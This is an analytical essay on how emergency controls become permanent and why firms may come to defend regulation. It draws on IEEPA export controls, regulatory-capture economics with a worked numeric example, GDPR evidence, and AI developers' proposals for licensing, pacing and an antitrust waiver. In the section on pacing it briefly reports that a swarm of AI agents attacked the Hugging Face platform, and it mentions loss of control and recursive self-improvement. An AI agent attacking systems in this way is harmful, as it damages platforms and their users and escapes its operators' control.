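An emergency can also make a programme permanent by keeping it in force until Congress writes it into ordinary law. This happened with American export controls, which rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Act had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly let it lapse. Each time, the president declared an emergency under IEEPA to keep the existing regulations in force. The Brennan Center lists six such emergencies. The first lasted from October to December 1983, the second from March 1984 to July 1985, and the third from 1990 to 1993. The fourth began in the summer of 1994 and was replaced within weeks by a fifth, which ran until April 2001. George W. Bush declared the sixth in August 2001. In the gaps between emergencies, Congress had temporarily revived the Act.

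The sixth emergency ran for 17 years before Congress passed a replacement, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export controls rested on emergency authority for about 28 of the 35 years between October 1983 and August 2018. Bush's order named a threat "related to the expiration" of the statute, so for most of that time the formal emergency was that Congress had not legislated.

Presidents had earlier used the Trading with the Enemy Act, the 1917 statute behind Roosevelt's bank closure, to keep export controls in force when their statutory authority lapsed. Goitein notes that Congress copied the relevant language into IEEPA and expected presidents to use it the same way. The export-control emergencies are therefore a better example of how an emergency removes the pressure on Congress to decide than of officials clinging to power after a crisis. If the controls had stopped in 2001, Congress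 would have had to restore them or explain why not.

The new statute did not end the emergency either, because it left three sanctions provisions of the 1979 Act in place and had the president carry them out under IEEPA. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) cites this as the reason the 2001 emergency "must continue in effect". Congress received another renewal in August 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, 2026). The main programme no longer needs renewing, because the 2018 Act has no expiry date. If the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic rested on that Act, as the department's export controls now generally do, it would not have needed annual renewal to stay in force.

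A newer programme, which concerns AI directly, moved from emergency to statute much faster. On 9 August 2023 Biden declared an emergency over American investment in sensitive technologies in "countries of concern". The Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. They ban some investments in China-linked companies working on semiconductors, AI systems or quantum technologies, and require investors to report others, as Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* sets out. Trump kept the programme and renewed the emergency in August 2025.

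Congress wrote the programme into law on 18 December 2025, 28 months after the declaration, through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of that year's defence bill. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) says the Act gives the programme express statutory authority but leaves the existing rules unchanged until the Treasury writes new ones, due by March 2027. The new version will add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, Venezuela for as long as the Maduro regime lasts, and further technologies, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). It is less certain how much stricter the programme will be in practice, since Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says the Treasury's choices could widen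 some parts and narrow others.

This route to permanence does not show up in r. Once the new rules are in place, a president could let the 2023 emergency lapse. The list would then show that emergency as having ended after a few years, even though investors still faced the same restrictions or tighter ones.

It is also the route that critics of long emergencies recommend. Goitein argues that when a crisis reveals a lasting need, Congress should change the law rather than leave the president to govern by renewal. Congress has to vote on a statute, and Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) describes this one as the product of several years' deliberation and a bipartisan consensus. Congress might well have passed it without the emergency. The statute would be a ratchet in Higgs's sense only if the working programme changed what Congress was willing to enact,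 for instance because investors had already paid to comply and stopped objecting, and the legislative record of a consensus cannot establish whether that happened.

### How much power the count represents

Defenders of long emergencies usually argue that most of them are not really emergencies. Of the 79 declarations that Goitein counted in 2024, presidents had issued 72 solely or mainly to impose economic sanctions on foreigners. IEEPA requires a president to declare an emergency before imposing these sanctions, so every new sanctions programme produces a declaration, whether or not anyone is alarmed. When Barack Obama declared an emergency over Venezuela in 2015, he cited an "unusual and extraordinary threat". After Venezuela's president protested, Ben Rhodes, a White House adviser, said that Venezuela posed no such threat and that the words were "a framework for how we formalize these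 executive orders".

On this view, the 53 emergencies in force amount to roughly 50 sanctions programmes and trade measures, most of them meant to last. Congress has tolerated the practice for decades. Goitein reports that presidents have never used nearly 70 percent of their emergency powers. Some emergencies have little effect. In 2014 Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency over Iraqi property but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026.

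The defence holds for the number of emergencies, which is a poor measure of how much power presidents are using. It is less persuasive about unused powers, because a president can use an old emergency for a new purpose. The clearest case is the emergency that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reported its latest renewal in September. Bush used it to call up reservists for the war in Iraq, and in 2017 Trump used it to deal with a shortage of Air Force pilots.

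In 2015 Obama declared an emergency over malicious hacking from abroad. The Brennan Center lists Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI among the later orders that amended it. Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was signed. But he has kept renewing the hacking emergency, so the authority behind the AI order is still available.

The renewal rate for an emergency control on AI developers would depend partly on its legal form. A control aimed at foreign access to American models, or at theft by a foreign state, would fit IEEPA, and presidents renew IEEPA emergencies almost automatically. A halt to automated research inside American companies would fit IEEPA badly, because the threat would come mainly from within the United States. It would look more like the domestic emergencies, which ended within about three years. Those emergencies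 burdened or visibly affected large numbers of Americans, who could complain to Congress. But everybody can see when a hurricane or an epidemic is over. A danger from AI research might have no visible end, and a president deciding whether to renew the control would then have to rely on the judgement of the agencies and companies closest to the work.

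## Why a firm may defend a control it once opposed

Those companies would have a stake in the decision, and the stake can change over time. A firm that fought a control when the government proposed it may want to keep the control three years later. Even if its view of the danger hasn't changed, it may have already paid the cost of complying, while its would-be rivals have not.

### Why firms want barriers

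In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that an industry generally acquires the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists had criticised the American transport regulator for favouring the railways. Stigler thought the criticism was misplaced because favouring the railways was the regulator's ordinary business, just as selling groceries is a grocery chain's.

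George Stigler's main question was why industries ask for rules when they could ask for money. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. He argued that the refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that opened a refinery. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

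Firms also use rules against rivals in neighbouring industries. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but just 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls that trucks could not match, and where roads were better. The finding about roads is as consistent with ordinary public concern about road damage as with lobbying. His tests on occupational licensing gave weaker results, which he called "not robust".

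An anniversary essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article, with the phrase "as a rule" as the main example. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman takes a softer view. A rule can improve health or safety on balance and still burden small firms more than large ones. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now treat the article and the phrase as nearly the same.

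Few controls ban newcomers outright. Most impose a cost on everyone, and it seems odd that a firm would welcome a higher cost for itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when it would. They consider one large firm and many small ones. If a rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, they produce less and the market price rises. The large firm gains, even if it sells no more than before, when

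k × (rise in rivals' marginal cost) > rise in its own average cost.

Here k is the fraction of the rivals' extra cost that ends up in the price. It is close to 1 when customers have no alternative and close to 0 when a small price rise drives them away. If a rule adds 10 to the rivals' cost per unit and k is 0.6, the price rises by 6, and the large firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than 6, even if no rival closes. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards, which may cost a dominant firm almost nothing, as one way to raise rivals' costs.

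Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the literature on raising rivals' costs traditionally dealt with variable costs, which rise with output. A safety audit costs roughly the same however much a firm sells, and a firm that has paid for one has no reason to produce less afterwards. A fixed cost therefore helps incumbents mainly by keeping other firms out of the market or driving them out.

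### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Two firms sell AI services in a market that one other firm could join. In a textbook model where firms choose how much to produce, each of n equal firms earns 3,600/(n+1)² a year, so each earns 400 if there are two firms and 225 if there are three. The government then imposes a control that costs each firm 2,100 up front for secure facilities and a first audit, then 20 a year to maintain. Everyone looks ten years ahead and, for simplicity, values a dollar in the tenth year as much as a dollar today.

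After running costs, the third firm would earn 205 a year, or 2,050 over the decade. Entry costs 2,100, so the firm would lose 50 and stays out. Each incumbent expects to earn 380 a year, or 3,800 over the decade, which leaves 1,700 after paying the 2,100. Without the control, the third firm would enter and each incumbent would earn 225 a year, or 2,250 over the decade. The incumbents sincerely oppose the control because keeping out a competitor is worth less to each of them than the 2,100 they would pay.

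The government imposes the control anyway, and each incumbent pays 2,100. Soon afterwards somebody proposes repeal, which would not return that money. Keeping the control is now worth 3,800 to each incumbent and repeal is worth 2,250, so each would spend up to 1,550 to keep a rule that it would earlier have spent up to 550 to prevent. The total change, 2,100, equals each firm's sunk cost.

| Situation | Value to an incumbent if the control stays | Value if there is no control | What the control is worth to it |
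|---|---|---|---|
| Before paying, third firm outside | 1,700 | 2,250 | −550 |
| After paying, third firm outside | 3,800 | 2,250 | +1,550 |
| After all three firms have paid | 2,050 | 2,250 | −200 |
| Before paying, if the one-off cost is only 500 | 1,550 | 2,250 | −700 |
| Incumbents exempt from the one-off cost | 3,800 | 2,250 | +1,550 |

If all three firms are already operating and have paid, the control keeps nobody out and is only a running cost, so each firm would spend up to 200 to get rid of it. But three firms might not all stay in the market when the control is introduced. Before paying, each would foresee a loss of 50, so one would do better to close. The remaining two would be in the same position as the original pair, and would defend the control once they had paid.

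A low entry cost also prevents the reversal. If complying had a one-off cost of 500, the third firm would enter because it would still make 1,550 over the decade, and the incumbents would want repeal both before and after paying. In this market the incumbents change sides only if the one-off cost is above 2,050. A government that paid for every newcomer's first audit could remove the incumbents' reason to defend the control without relaxing any safety requirement.

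The result depends on how far ahead a firm plans and when it expects the control to be repealed. A third firm that planned for eleven years would expect to make 155 and would enter, while one that valued future profits less than present ones would be even more reluctant. A firm that thinks the control will end in three years has good reason to wait for free entry rather than pay 2,100 now. A control may therefore keep out more entrants if everyone believes it is temporary than if they believe it is permanent.

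The two incumbents together would spend up to 3,100 to keep the control. Repeal would be worth 2,250 to the third firm and, in the same textbook model, about 2,125 to customers over ten years through lower prices and higher output. Leaving out any safety benefit of the control, the side that wants repeal therefore has more to gain, about 4,375 against 3,100. It may still lose, because the customers may be millions of people with a few dollars each at stake, and the third firm may not exist yet. Stigler thought losses spread so thinly would generally be ignored in politics, because learning about such a rule takes more effort than a voter's loss from it is worth.

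### Why repeal is harder than refusal

*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) found the usual explanation for long-lived policies, that interest groups defend them, incomplete. A group strong enough to keep a subsidy should also have been strong enough to obtain it, so the subsidy would exist today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it. Showing that the earlier decision matters requires showing how it changed what the group was willing to do.

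In their model, a firm can operate in either of two sectors, one of which a policy favours, and moving between them costs s. A firm outside the favoured sector values the policy at the extra profit minus s, because it would have to move to benefit. A firm already inside values it at the extra profit plus s, because without the policy it would have to move back. Moving therefore raises the firm's willingness to pay for the policy by 2s. In the worked example, it rises by only the sunk cost, because the incumbents can stop complying for free. If repeal also meant dismissing staff and breaking contracts, they would defend the control harder.

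Coate and Morris assume a policymaker who cares about both national wealth and personal gain, so the firm has to offer enough to make up for the harm the policy does. That harm is smaller once the firm has moved, because ending the policy would then mean spending money on moving back. The policymaker therefore accepts less at the same time as the firm is willing to pay more.

The model shows that policies can persist in this way, but not how often they do. It assumes that customers never organise and that voters do not respond by electing somebody harder to influence. It fits best when there is one firm, or several that act together. If each firm hopes the others will pay for the lobbying, the lobbying can collapse even when the total benefit is large. Frontier AI has few developers, so this is less likely there than in an industry of hundreds.

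Two of the model's results complicate the case against temporary controls. Politicians who foresee that a policy will persist may refuse to introduce it, even when a temporary version would benefit everyone. And an outside condition that suspends a policy for one period can end it permanently, because the firm moves away and no longer values the policy enough to pay for its return. A lapse in an AI control would reduce its value to incumbents in this way only if they dismantled their compliance operations during the lapse and would have to pay to rebuild them.

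When a privilege is sold, the buyer gains a reason to defend it. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, argued that many programmes designed to help an industry seem to leave its members no better off than anyone else because the gain goes to the people in the industry at the start, and later owners pay for it in the purchase price. If a licence brings in an extra $20,000 a year and investors expect a return of 5 percent, it will sell for about $400,000. Its buyer will earn only an ordinary return, but repeal would wipe out the $400,000 the buyer paid. New York's taxi medallions, the permits a cab needs to pick up passengers on the street, rose in value by more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, according to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, and one sold for $1.26 million.

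Holcombe (2019) makes explicit in *Transitional gains and rent extraction* that the transitional gains trap requires an asset people must own to collect the gain. If anyone can join the beneficiaries, the gain disappears. Tullock (1986) recalled in *Transitional Gains and Transfers* that Alaska once considered paying its oil revenue to residents in cash, but then realised that other Americans could move there and claim a share. Under a licensing regime for AI, the asset would be shares in the licensed developers. A pension fund that bought shares after the control was introduced, at a price that reflected the expectation of few competitors, would have received no windfall but would still lose from repeal.

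Repeal can be worth more to the losers than the control is to its holders, so the losers could in principle buy the holders out. In the worked example, any total payment between 3,100 and 4,375 would leave everyone better off. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that such deals fail because it is hard to make a credible promise to pay. A firm that gave up its licence this year would have to trust later legislatures to keep sending the money.

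A firm can also change sides without having spent anything, because it did not know beforehand that the control would suit it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, illustrate this with a vote on a trade reform. Put in terms of 100 people, 60 work in a protected sector and 40 in an export sector. The reform would give 0.2 to each person in the export sector and to 20 people in the protected sector, and take 0.2 from each of the other 40 in the protected sector, so 60 people would gain. But nobody in the protected sector knows which 20 will gain, so each of the 60 expects to lose 0.067 on average, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If a government imposed it anyway, the 60 who gained would vote to keep it.

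Fernandez and Rodrik had in mind Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened the economy against the wishes of business, which later became the new policy's strongest defender. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on their model under the same title, adds that a reform draws people into the activities it favours, and that they then vote to keep it even if, with full knowledge, they would have rejected it at the start.

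Much the same could happen with a licensing requirement for AI research. Every developer might oppose it while any of them could be refused a licence, but those that received one would then know they benefited from the requirement. The people who would gain most from repeal might not know it, since some would be engineers who would have founded companies without the requirement. Uncertainty would not protect a control that turned out to hurt most of the firms that had supported it, because they would discover this and could press for repeal.

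The timing of a firm's change of mind would help tell these explanations apart. If sunk costs are responsible, its position should shift after it has paid to comply. If uncertainty is responsible, its position should shift when the government announces who has a licence, even if nobody has spent much by then.

### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, restricts how organisations collect and use personal data. It imposed new costs on firms of very different sizes on the same day, which makes it useful here even though it is not an emergency control.

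In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for jobs such as advertising and measuring audiences, before and after the GDPR took effect. A week after it did, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and those owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

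Johnson and colleagues did not have the vendors' revenues, so they measured concentration by how many sites used each vendor. The overall effect had also disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators scrutinised most. The mechanism may also differ from the one in the worked example. A website that fears a fine may drop a vendor it knows little about, even if that vendor can easily afford to comply. AI developers could face something similar if hospitals and banks bought only from firms approved by a well-known auditor.

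*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In the paper's model of how apps enter the market and attract users, the law reduces both the benefit to consumers and total app use by about a third in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy.

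The fall in entry most closely matches the third firm in the worked example. But comparing one store before and after a date can mix the law's effect with other changes, such as Google's removal of poor apps. Counting apps also gives a little-used app the same weight as a popular one, and the estimated long-run losses depend on the study's model. Neither GDPR study tested whether the firms that gained later defended the law, so they support the economic half of the argument much better than the political half.

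Conversable Economist describes similar American examples from Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks closed under the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. The banking example is weaker than it sounds, because the number of small American banks had already been falling for decades.

### Audits, exemptions and thresholds in AI rules

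A $20 million audit costs 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $100 million. How much this matters depends on a newcomer's other costs. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, estimated that training the most capable models cost over $100 million and would cost $1 billion by 2027 if trends held. A $20 million audit will seldom deter a company that can raise $1 billion. It is a more serious barrier for developers who can build capable models cheaply, such as university groups and small firms that adapt open-weight models.

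The same proposal would require a firm to get authorisation before training any model above a high computing threshold. After training, the firm would carry out agreed experiments, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release. An entrant would therefore pay part of the cost before knowing whether its model worked. But incumbents would have to repeat the process for each new model, so they would keep paying much of the cost too. That weakens their reason to defend the system, though they would retain their secure buildings, trained staff and experience of what the regulator accepts.

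Exempting existing firms has a stronger effect than any audit fee. In the worked example, the incumbents opposed the control only because they had to pay the 2,100. If the government charges that sum only to newcomers, the control is worth 1,550 to each incumbent from the first day. Lawyers call this grandfathering, and Kaplow (2003) discusses it in *Transition Policy* alongside other ways of handling a change in the law, such as compensating those who lose and taxing those who gain. A government in an emergency would have honest reasons to choose grandfathering. Firms invested under the old rules, and an order that exempts existing products will meet less resistance and disrupt fewer customers.

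In American trucking, an exemption for existing firms also covered their later growth. When federal licensing of interstate carriers began in the mid-1930s, firms could claim a certificate because they were already in business. By October 1936, such claims made up more than 82,000 of about 84,500 applications, according to Stigler's figures. A licensed carrier could add trucks under the certificate it already had. The number of carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

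An exemption for an existing AI model would normally be worth much less than a trucking certificate, because models go out of date quickly. It would resemble a certificate more closely if it also covered later versions of the model, or the research systems that the firm uses to build successor models.

Thresholds have the opposite effect at first, because they exempt small firms. A firm has to pay for compliance only once it grows past the threshold. Suppose the third firm in the worked example could stay below the threshold and earn 150 a year without complying. It would earn 1,500 over ten years, whereas growing into a full competitor would lose it 50. It would therefore stay small, or sell itself to an incumbent that had already paid to comply. California's $500 million revenue threshold could in principle discourage growth in this way, but the effect is probably slight, because publishing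 a safety framework and reporting incidents costs a firm of that size little. A threshold for a research licence could discourage growth much more.

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold in computing power would also gradually cover firms far behind the leaders. *Certified Safe* reported that the computing power used in training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that rate, a model at the frontier today would use less than a sixteenth of the computing power of a frontier model two years from now. Officials would have to keep raising the threshold to exempt the firms that are behind, and incumbents could oppose each increase on safety grounds. They might be right, if better methods had made the smaller models dangerous.

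Stigler argues that we should not expect every rule to favour the largest firms, because small firms are numerous and have votes, which gives them more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Start-ups that use AI are numerous enough to win exemptions in this way, but those that could train a frontier model are too few.

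*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) proposes avoiding the problem by relying on general law. On this view, rules written for a new technology tend to entrench incumbents, whereas the law of fraud, contract and injury applies to everyone and has adapted to earlier inventions. General law involves no licences or thresholds, though large firms can still afford better lawyers. It is weak in an emergency because courts mostly act after somebody has been harmed, and a government that halts AI research is trying to prevent a harm that no court could put right.

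### Permission to automate AI research

Permission to run automated AI research might let a firm keep improving while its rivals wait, because one product of the research is a better system for doing research. By comparison, a taxi medallion lets its owner earn more but does not make the cab faster every year.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a licensed developer doubles its research productivity each year while an unlicensed one improves by 25 percent. The licensed firm is 1.6 times as productive as the unlicensed one after one year and about 4 times as productive after three. If the government then repealed the control, the unlicensed firm could start automating its own research, but it would be far behind.

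Such a lead would reduce the amount incumbents would spend to prevent repeal. In the worked example, the third firm competes on equal terms as soon as the control ends. If it needed four years to catch up, each incumbent would earn 400 a year for four years and 225 a year for the next six, a total of 2,950. Keeping the control would still be worth 3,800 to each incumbent, so each would spend up to 850 to save it, rather than 1,550. Because the lead would partly protect incumbents after the control ended, firms might compete hardest over who gets the first permissions, and a control that ended on schedule could still leave a market with few competitors.

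The actual lead might also be smaller than these numbers. Researchers change jobs, rivals learn from published work and released products, and progress may depend on computing power that automation cannot supply. A licence that required human approval at every step could slow its holder so much that foreign developers overtook it. The licensed firms might then be the first to ask for repeal.

A halt that applied to every developer would give incumbents less to defend than a licence granted to a few. They would keep their rank, but none of them could use automated research to pull further ahead, and each would have expensive computers that it could not use as planned. A government that wants a control the leading firms will not fight to preserve is therefore safer with a general halt than with selective permission, although a halt also gives up whatever the permitted research would have achieved.

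## What AI companies have asked governments for, and who would gain

Leading AI developers have asked governments to regulate them since 2023, and critics have accused them for almost as long of wanting a barrier to entry. The requested rules would apply to different sets of firms, and the accusation fits some requests much better than others.

### Licences, then tests

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above some level of capability and withdraw licences from firms that broke its safety rules. That month OpenAI also wrote that companies and open-source projects below the threshold should not need licences or audits. Altman gave no figure for the threshold, so nobody could tell how many firms would need a licence. The proposal would have been at least as hard on newcomers as any request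 since, because an entrant above the threshold would have needed permission before it had a product to sell or any record with the agency.

OpenAI then moved away from licensing. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that compulsory government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In June 2026 OpenAI took a position in between in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. It wanted democratic governments to decide the pace of AI, rather than "any one lab, company, or special interest group". The most capable systems would have to be evaluated before release, but Khan (2026) points out in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the evaluator could not block them. An entrant would have to pay for the tests and wait for the results, but could not be refused permission to release.

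Anthropic asked for more that month. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that a government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. The company's own proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results, hire an independent evaluator and protect their systems against hackers, including those working for foreign states. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.

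These duties would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, but the company-size test would still exempt universities, most start-ups and nearly everyone who adapts an existing model. However, if training a frontier model costs $1 billion by 2027, as *Certified Safe* projected, a well-funded start-up with no sales would come under the rules at about the time it became a serious competitor.

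Delay could cost such a firm much more than an audit. If an evaluation took three months and the firm was spending $1 billion a year on research, it would spend $250 million with nothing to sell, while incumbents went on selling their older models. These figures are illustrative, and the real cost would depend on how the government wrote the rules. The power to reverse a release would burden developers of open-weight models most, because they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

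Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's proposal on 10 June. Two days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic's own models. The order lacked the safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions that Amodei had asked for. Anthropic kept asking for binding rules after its own release was blocked, which is some evidence that it was not counting on the government using this power only against others.

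### A slower pace, and help with antitrust law

In July 2026, staff at leading AI labs signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing AI progress. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that summer.

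His first step was to give outside evaluators the same continuous access to a company that its employees have. Anthropic committed to this and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

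Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers lose if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, much as they do if rivals agree to raise prices. Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate the talks "or at least enable" them, and to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

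A private agreement to slow down would benefit entrants, because it would bind only the companies that joined it. An entrant could stay out, keep improving at full speed and win customers from the members. The members would therefore soon want the government to impose the agreement on everyone. That request would be sensible if the danger is real, because one reckless outsider could defeat the agreement's purpose, but members would also make it if they only wanted to protect their market.

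Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A sympathetic reader will think this answers the usual objection that a company slowing down alone would fall behind, while a critic will see it as describing a market in which no company has to worry about being overtaken.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments; testing and auditing; embedded evaluators; speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people in the loop); and pacing the frontier. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, linked the timing to that change. The first three principles would cost an entrant roughly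 what the June proposal would. The costs of the last two depend on a detail that whoever drafts the law would have to settle.

Suppose the leading developer's models score 100 on some measure of capability and an entrant's score 50. If the law lets every firm improve by at most 20 percent a year, the leader keeps its advantage. After three years it scores 173 and the entrant 86, so the entrant is still half as good and the gap in points has grown. If the limit applies only to the most capable models, the leader's advantage can erode. An entrant that can improve by 60 percent a year until it reaches the frontier would catch up during the third year. Which of these limits a company supports during drafting would be better evidence of its motives than its support for pacing in general.

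### The antitrust lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and they ask for an injunction and three times their losses.

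The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They argue that Amodei's remark about a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's decision not to wait for one shows intent. A court might disagree, because companies that fix prices don't usually ask in public whether their conduct is lawful.

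The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if companies control safety through "private self-serving agreements". Nor do the plaintiffs object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or for an exemption. Such an objection would have been difficult, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to lobby together, even if they want to hurt a rival. That case concerned railways that had campaigned for laws against long-distance truckers. Under American law, a pact among AI companies is therefore suspect, but the companies are free to ask the government to impose the same terms on everybody.

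The companies could defend an agreement on how to test models, because shared standards can help customers who cannot judge safety for themselves. An agreement to slow down is harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on price competition between its members. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous and left that judgement to Congress. The case came up again when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about a safety slowdown. Most of them opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, and one warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust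 Debate* argues that existing law already lets the companies cooperate more than the talk of a waiver suggests.

A class action like *Buist* usually takes many months to reach a first ruling on whether the plaintiffs have a valid claim, so for now its allegations are unproven. The case does qualify one point in Stigler's theory, that customers with small individual losses will stay unorganised. A class action lets a lawyer organise them, and the prospect of triple damages gives the lawyer a reason to do so. Customers have no comparable remedy against a control that Congress has enacted.

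### Who accuses the companies, and of what

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws he thought were damaging start-ups. Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation in September 2026 but signed the voluntary White House accord with them later that month.

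Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Companies could sincerely make both requests if they believe the danger is close and legislation is slow. They could also make both to get the benefit of a cartel through whichever is granted first. An exemption would reduce the authority of Ferguson's own agency, which would otherwise enforce antitrust law against such an agreement.

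Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described the version that senators had secured earlier in the year as narrow too. The scope matters because a waiver that let companies agree on release dates could increase their profits a great deal, while one that only let them share test results and warn each other of incidents would do little for their profits.

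Critics on the left and the right have reached similar conclusions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, calls the request for an exemption a ruse but argues that safety talks should go ahead under a different structure until Washington offers "real leadership". In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the conservative columnist Carney (2026) thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business created the rules and so has no need to capture them. His point fits Stigler's view that industries usually acquire regulation on purpose, but a rule that business drafted can still serve the public.

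### The companies' reply, and Yandle's theory

The companies mainly answer that the rules they support are aimed at themselves. California's heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, as would most of the duties Anthropic has proposed. When Sacks made his accusation, Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so Anthropic would lose money if regulation held start-ups back. A power to block releases would also threaten the largest developers most, because they release the most capable models.

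This answers Sacks's complaint, which was about start-ups in general. It is a weaker answer to the argument about entry at the frontier, because a potential rival there would be big enough to come under the rules. Of the companies' requests, the selective permissions and speed limits could do the most to protect their position, and the duties to test and publish could do the least.

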